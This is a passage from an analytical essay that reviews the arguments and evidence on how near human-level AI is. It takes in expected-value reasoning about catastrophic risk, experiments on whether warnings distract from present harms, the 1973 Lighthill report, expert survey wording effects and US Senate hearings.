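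Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, places the burden of proof on those who predict that AI progress will stop. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will surpass people. But progress can level off before AI reaches that point, and the argument doesn't specify when AI would reach it.

Each side treats its own forecast as the default, in which nothing changes. Hattiangadi and colleagues expect machines to stay below the human level, while Alexander expects them to keep improving. Neither default is obviously right, so both need evidence.

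Deciding what to do, unlike deciding what to believe, depends partly on how much harm a mistake would cause. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person who is having a heart attack would be worse. Price concludes that those who would dismiss catastrophic risks from AI have the heavier burden of proof. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, had set an even lower threshold for action, writing that "if there is any truth to these concerns", the world cannot safely go without a policy.

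### A small calculation

An invented example shows how far this reasoning goes. Suppose that if human-level AI arrives within ten years, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. Preparing now would cost $10 billion and halve that chance. Preparation is worth the money if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability that human-level AI arrives within ten years, r is the reduction in the chance of disaster (0.05), L is the loss and C is the cost of preparing. The left side comes to $500 billion × p, so preparing is worth the cost if p is above 2 per cent. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that human-level AI is more than ten years away puts p at 5 per cent, and so should still prepare.

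The table adds a more drastic option, a halt that would cost $1 trillion and remove the danger entirely.

| Chance of human-level AI within ten years | Expected saving from preparing (cost $10 billion) | Expected saving from a halt (cost $1,000 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| 2% | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 5% | $25 billion | $50 billion |
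| 20% | $100 billion | $200 billion |

With these figures, preparation is well worthwhile at a 5 per cent chance, but a halt isn't worthwhile even at 20 per cent. So the argument that "the chance is small but the stakes are high" may justify a modest demand but not a drastic one. If the disaster were a hundred times worse, a halt would be worthwhile at any chance above 1 per cent, and much would then depend on how people value an outcome such as extinction.

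The reasoning breaks down when somebody invents the probability p. Under the formula, a person who guesses 20 per cent should prepare and one who guesses 0.1 per cent shouldn't, so the advice is no better supported than the guess. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, AI employees who exchange estimates of the probability of extinction have no framework for assigning one. The problem gets worse if the loss can be as large as one likes. In what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet by threatening to harm a trillion people by magic, and any probability above zero that the threat is real might seem to justify handing it over.

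Price replies that risk managers often have to work with rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price adds that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, so Pascal's mugging doesn't apply. This reply only answers people who believe those estimates are informed rather than made up.

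Often neither side needs an exact figure. In the example, a supporter of preparation only has to show that p is above 2 per cent, and an opponent that it is below. Trend lines, expert surveys and expected bottlenecks can all provide relevant evidence. Both sides have to support their estimates equally, even when an opponent's estimate is tiny.

Vivid examples can hide these conditions. In *Even 0.1% P(Doom) Is Unacceptable*, a June 2026 interview published by Shapira, the programmer Casey Muratori asked Shapira whether he would drive to work every day if each trip carried a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that destroyed humanity. Shapira said no. But a daily risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to about 22 per cent over 250 working days (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰), and staying off the road is a small sacrifice for one driver. A single 0.1 per cent risk from a new technology does not accumulate in this way, and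 forgoing the technology might mean forgoing cures for diseases.

### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

Some critics object to the warnings themselves, whatever the probabilities. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint is older than that, since some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) already worried that stories of superintelligence distracted from pressing issues. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

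1. Talk of existential risk, which they take to mean human extinction, increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies and politicians towards future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. The second premise assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another, though some measures could help with both. They accept that some distraction is possible, since a measure against biased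 training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential threats, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

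Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, the rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). The third and largest study found no significant change. In every group of that study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

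This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, because someone answering a survey can rate both dangers as serious, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose. The participants also answered after a single set of headlines, not months of coverage. The headlines concerned catastrophe, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of saying that AGI is *near*. Hoes drew a suitably limited conclusion in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

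Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to crowd out other concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced sustained public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, even campaigners who mainly fear extinction have a reason to talk about present harms.

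Hattiangadi and colleagues apply the distraction argument to climate change. They fear that the race for AGI could hasten irreversible warming, and they cite a forecast that AI will account for 3 per cent of the world's energy consumption by 2030. They also say that greenhouse gas emissions must fall by 18 per cent before the end of the decade to leave even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. By their figures, most of that cut would have to come from outside AI. They too appeal to a decisive moment, though they doubt that anyone will build AGI in time to help.

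Even proof that warnings about AGI distract from other problems would not show that AGI is far away, because a true warning can distract people too. Concern about AGI and concern about other problems can also lead to the same demand. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, finds it peculiar that people who fear climate catastrophe and people who fear AI hardly interact, even though many environmentalists already object to the growth of data centres. A voter who thinks AGI is a fantasy and one who expects it by 2030 could both support a limit on new data centres.

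## Effects on expectations, funding and policy

A claim that human-level AI is near may change what people expect, what they fund and which laws they support, whether or not it is right. Suppose a town council says that a railway station will open in 2030. A builder buys land beside the site, a baker signs a lease nearby and the school plans extra classrooms. They now need the station, so the council would lose their support by cancelling it. If 2030 passes without a station, they will be slower to believe the next announcement.

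### How a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists have studied such effects in science and technology since the 1990s, and Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, introduced a journal issue on the subject. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, explain why promises matter most before there is a product. Nobody can yet show that the invention is useful, but somebody has to go on paying for the work. The process has roughly three steps:

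1. A promise attracts money, staff and attention.
2. Other people make plans that depend on it, so researchers now have to deliver what they had only suggested was possible.
3. If they fail to deliver, the people who relied on them trust them less.

Moore's law helped to produce the growth it described. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned for the next doubling by an agreed date, and a firm that ignored the schedule risked falling behind.

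*Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* points out that much anticipation in science and technology is informal, so the promise could be an executive's remark on a podcast rather than an official forecast. Not every promise goes through all three steps. Brown describes people in the life sciences as constantly "buffeted" between hype and disappointment, but says this picture may be exaggerated.

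Experiments support some claims about these effects. Others rest on correlations, which can't show what caused what, or on argument alone.

| Claim | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a question changes the dates experts give | Experiment | It can double the expected wait |
| Hearing a nearer date makes the public more worried, or keener on new policies | Experiment | Generally not |
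| Progress in AI brings experts' dates forward | Association | Dates moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023 |
| Missed promises lead to cuts in funding | Association | Britain cut AI research after 1973, for several reasons |
| Promises of AGI attract investment | Association | Large promises and large investments came together |
| Critics help to keep the idea of a thinking machine alive | Argument by analogy | Untested |
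| Witnesses from industry shape what senators believe | Argument from quotations | Untested |

### The Lighthill report

The usual example of a broken promise in AI comes from Britain. In the 1960s the University of Edinburgh became the country's main centre for AI, largely through Donald Michie. His group built Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which paid for much of Britain's academic science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. It asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to review the field. Lighthill had made forecasts himself. Natale and Ballatore, in *Imagining the thinking machine*, cite his 1964 New Scientist article about what air travel would be like twenty years later.

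In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain. He was much more critical of research meant to connect the two, especially the attempt to build general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each of ten steps, there are 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, possible sequences, and with twenty steps there are 10²⁰. Methods that solved toy problems would therefore fail on real ones unless programmers supplied a great deal of knowledge about each subject.

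Lighthill compared what researchers had promised with what they had achieved. Respected scientists had written to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised readers to judge such predictions by how earlier ones had turned out. Predicting early dates may have helped the field raise money, but Lighthill used the predictions as evidence against it.

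The council printed replies alongside the report, and Lighthill debated several AI researchers on television. One of them, John McCarthy, who had named the field, objected that Lighthill had left out its central purpose. McCarthy saw AI as the study of problem solving itself, whether by brains or machines, so he thought researchers did not have to justify it as automation or brain science.

Cuts followed, but accounts differ on how far the report caused them. In their textbook, Russell and Norvig say that the government relied on the report when it ended support for AI at all but two universities. They add that people in the field tell a more colourful story of political ambitions and personal animosities. Jim Howe, who worked at Edinburgh, wrote that the report provoked a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics. He also describes tensions between Edinburgh's senior researchers,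 which led the university to review and reorganise its AI departments.

The historian Jon Agar argued in 2020 that the council had steered the apparently independent report at an early stage. He also traced Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. If Agar is right, the council already had doubts, and Lighthill would have disliked some of this research even if nobody had made rash predictions.

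American researchers also lost money in the 1970s, although Britain's Science Research Council had no control over their funding. From 1969 Congress had pressed the Defense Department to pay only for research with a direct military purpose. The Lighthill report probably made the British cuts easier to justify, and perhaps deeper, but the evidence doesn't support calling it their only cause.

In 1983 the British government began to spend heavily on AI again through the Alvey programme. British researchers had still not fulfilled their earlier promises, but ministers were responding to the promises of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which also went unfulfilled.

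### The thinking machine in two magazines

In the familiar history of AI, researchers promise too much, disappoint people and lose their funding. Natale and Ballatore accept this account of the funding but not of the idea of a thinking machine, because people were already attacking that idea in the optimistic years and it persisted after the cuts.

Natale and Ballatore studied two magazines that scientists and engineers read, Scientific American and New Scientist, from the 1950s to the mid-1970s. They collected 1,240 articles from the first and about 600 from the second, then chose about 100 from each for close reading. They call the idea of the thinking machine a "myth", meaning a story about a technology that people keep repeating and acting on. Such a story may turn out to be true.

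They found three recurring patterns:

- Writers borrowed concepts from other fields. A 1971 headline in New Scientist announced that a Japanese robot had "real feeling", though the article was about its sense of touch.
- Writers treated present shortcomings as future achievements. In 1964 one contributor had no doubt that within twenty years a single computer would control the traffic in the busier parts of British cities.
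- People constantly disputed the claims. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a machine as complex as the brain, built from the vacuum tubes of the day, would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it.

Natale and Ballatore show that leading researchers, as well as journalists, promoted the image of the computer as an "awesome thinking machine", in articles under their own names. This corrects the common belief, expressed in an earlier study by Dianne Martin, that journalists were to blame for the image and computer scientists tried to correct it. Natale and Ballatore also show that sceptics were challenging the field by the early 1960s, contrary to the common belief that criticism began only after disappointment.

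The study can't show how common each pattern was, because it reports themes and examples instead of counts. Natale and Ballatore also chose these magazines because they discussed AI a good deal, and left out two others that had too little about it. Their sample is suitable for studying how people argued about AI, but it would exaggerate how much the ordinary reader heard about it.

Their boldest claim is that critics helped to keep the idea alive. The reasoning is roughly:

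1. A technological myth stays alive as long as it holds people's attention.
2. Controversy attracts attention.
3. Therefore critics of the thinking machine helped to keep the idea alive.

They support this with a comparison to parapsychology, the study of supposed paranormal phenomena. According to the sociologist David Hess, that field depends on a single debate in which both believers and sceptics take part. They also mention research suggesting that religious belief can coexist with doubt and may even need it.

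The argument that controversy keeps an idea alive is nearly true by definition if "alive" means "still under discussion", since people who argue about an idea are discussing it. The argument is much weaker if "alive" means that people believe the idea or fund it. Lighthill's criticism put AI on television but probably helped to reduce its funding. In 1989 two chemists claimed to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, and most laboratories abandoned the idea despite the furious controversy that followed.

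Progress could also explain the pattern, because an impressive new program draws both praise and criticism. To test the claim, researchers could compare technologies that began with similar promises but attracted different amounts of criticism, and see which ones kept the public's attention. Natale and Ballatore did not make such a comparison.

### "Deep hype" and the money for AGI

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes a kind of hype that lasts longer than ordinary hype, which tends to fade when a product disappoints. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so hardly anyone can check the promise now. After a failure, a company that promises AGI can change the application, the definition or the date. Makers of a narrowly defined product such as insulin find it hard to recover, because everyone knows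 what the product was supposed to do.

Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the promise of AGI open-ended. Four concern what AGI means, what it would be used for, when it would arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, international relations, human survival and ethics.

He argues that promoters present AGI as close enough to justify investment now but far enough away to protect them from being held to account. In September 2024, for instance, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. The phrase sounds more exact than it is, since three thousand days from then ends in December 2032 and five thousand in June 2038. In October 2024, Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer.

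These examples fit the theory, but not every forecaster behaves this way. The *AI 2027* team gave dates, graded its own predictions and published the results. Even a forecast of "a few thousand days" can eventually be checked. The claim that nobody can check promises about AGI is therefore too strong, though readers may have to wait years to check the vaguest ones.

As evidence that promises of AGI attract money, Belsunces Gonçalves cites Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and the funding round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI announced in April 2025, then a record for a private technology company. OpenAI said it would spend the money on AGI research. But its investors were also buying a share in ChatGPT, which already had a huge number of users, and the totals don't show how much they paid for the prospect of AGI and how much for the existing product.

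He doesn't explain how he chose the statements he discusses, so readers can't tell how typical they are. He also wrongly places the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development after a Senate hearing held that May. He calls AGI almost entirely speculative, but acknowledges that visible progress in generative AI makes the promise of AGI more believable. Investors impressed by that progress would be responding to evidence as well as hype, even if they overestimated what that evidence showed.

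A better test would check whether AI companies that talk about AGI raise more money than similar companies that don't. Researchers could also show investors the same business plan with and without a promise of AGI. Until someone runs such a test, "deep hype" is a useful description of how a promise might survive missed dates, but there is little evidence of how much money the promise brings in.

### How wording moves experts' dates

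There is much better evidence on how the wording of a question affects the dates experts give. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

In the survey, researchers asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when machines could perform every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, they told respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only what would be feasible. For each question, the researchers turned every person's answers into a curve of probability over time and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent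 in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

The 69-year gap is hard to justify. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in any job, so occupations should become automatable no later than tasks. Anything a surgeon does could count as a task, even though a respondent might think the job is more than a collection of tasks. The gap was larger in earlier editions of the survey, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

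Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. The two questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well have made full automation seem further off. The gap therefore shows that the way of asking affects the answers, but not which part of the wording is responsible.

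In a second, cleaner comparison, the researchers randomly assigned half the respondents to give the number of years until an event had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of happening. The other half estimated how likely the event was within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Someone who thinks there is an even chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" to the first kind of question and "50 per cent" to the second. But for the automation of all tasks, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34.

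| What the question covered | How people answered | Expected wait from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | Gave years for fixed probabilities | 17 years |
| Every task | Gave probabilities for fixed years | 34 years |
| Every task | Both methods combined | 24 years |
| The respondent's own area of AI | Estimated progress so far, which the researchers extrapolated | 19 years |
| Every occupation | Both methods combined | 93 years |

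This experiment shows that many experts don't have a fixed date in mind. They work out an answer when someone asks, and the question influences it. A proponent can truthfully report that AI researchers expect full automation by 2047, while a sceptic can cite the same survey for 2116, so anyone who quotes either date should also quote the question.

Experts also disagree when they answer the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81 per cent, while another quarter put it at 30 per cent.

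Changes over time are easier to interpret than any single date, as long as the question stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. In the six years before the 2022 survey, the date for tasks had moved by only one year. Even respondents given the question format that produced later dates expected a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined 2022 figure.

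ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the researchers may have been responding to what the new models could do. But they also heard more people announce that AGI was near in those months, and the survey results can't be used to separate the two influences. Grace (2025) had run the survey four times by October 2025, so the 2023 dates are not the latest. A newer edition could change the dates without changing the experiment's finding about wording.

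### When the public hears a date

People who say that AI is near often hope that the date will prompt others to act. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether it does in a March 2024 experiment, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the control group read no forecast.

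The text warned that machines might replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated several policies. Psychologists have found that people tend to think of distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, so one might expect an earlier date to feel more pressing.

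Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job losses, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their views on policy were no different.

UC Merced's announcement *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) says at one point that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. This conflicts with the study's abstract and with the announcement's own statement that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a date two years away. That is possible, but a significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 do not show that the two groups differed.

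The announcements give no effect sizes, but the sample size shows roughly what the experiment could detect. With four equal groups of 610 people, a standard comparison of two groups has an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference of about

2.8 × √(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.16

standard deviations. An effect of that size would move an average person from the middle of the range to about the 56th percentile. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller one, but it is good evidence against the idea that a nearer date causes widespread alarm.

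Three earlier experiments by Zhang had similar results. *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports that making people more aware of automation at work did not increase their support for policies to prepare for it. Those experiments didn't vary the date. Reading can change other beliefs about AI, as headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

All these participants read a short text and answered soon afterwards. Hearing the same date from many sources for a year might affect people more. Neither of Zhang's studies tested investors or officials, who might react differently from the general public because planning for future technology is part of their work.

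### Six Senate hearings

Legislators hear forecasts directly from the people who build AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach read the statements for recurring themes and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators shared: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values.

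In her best example, a qualification disappeared between the two hearings. At the first, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems couldn't. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar pattern in a 1990 study of missile guidance, in which people who only use or support a technology can be more confident in it than its builders, who know its weaknesses.

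Leach's evidence that industry caused the senators' beliefs is weaker. She quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken it from Dally's testimony. Leach also quotes a witness who warned about China's approach, but Senator Chris Coons had raised his concern about Chinese AI four hearings earlier, at the first hearing. The senators may have picked up these ideas from industry elsewhere, or both groups may have taken them from the news.

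She also says that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but in her list she classes eight of the 21 purely as industry and another five as having present or past ties to it. The witnesses did not all agree. Gary Marcus, one of those five, told the first hearing that "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence", as Belsunces Gonçalves reports. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who testified at the second, had signed the letter calling for a pause.

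Leach argues that a belief in inevitability made senators unwilling to slow AI down, but someone can think that nobody will stop AI and still want to regulate it strictly. Senator Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," while complaining about a lack of rules and comparing the industry to a gold rush without enough law enforcement. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop the most advanced models to have a licence.

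Blumenthal also thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, so claims that such AI was near had reached the Senate. Leach's study doesn't show whether these claims affected what senators proposed. To find out, researchers could compare what each senator said and drafted before and after hearing a forecast, and include senators who did not attend the hearings.
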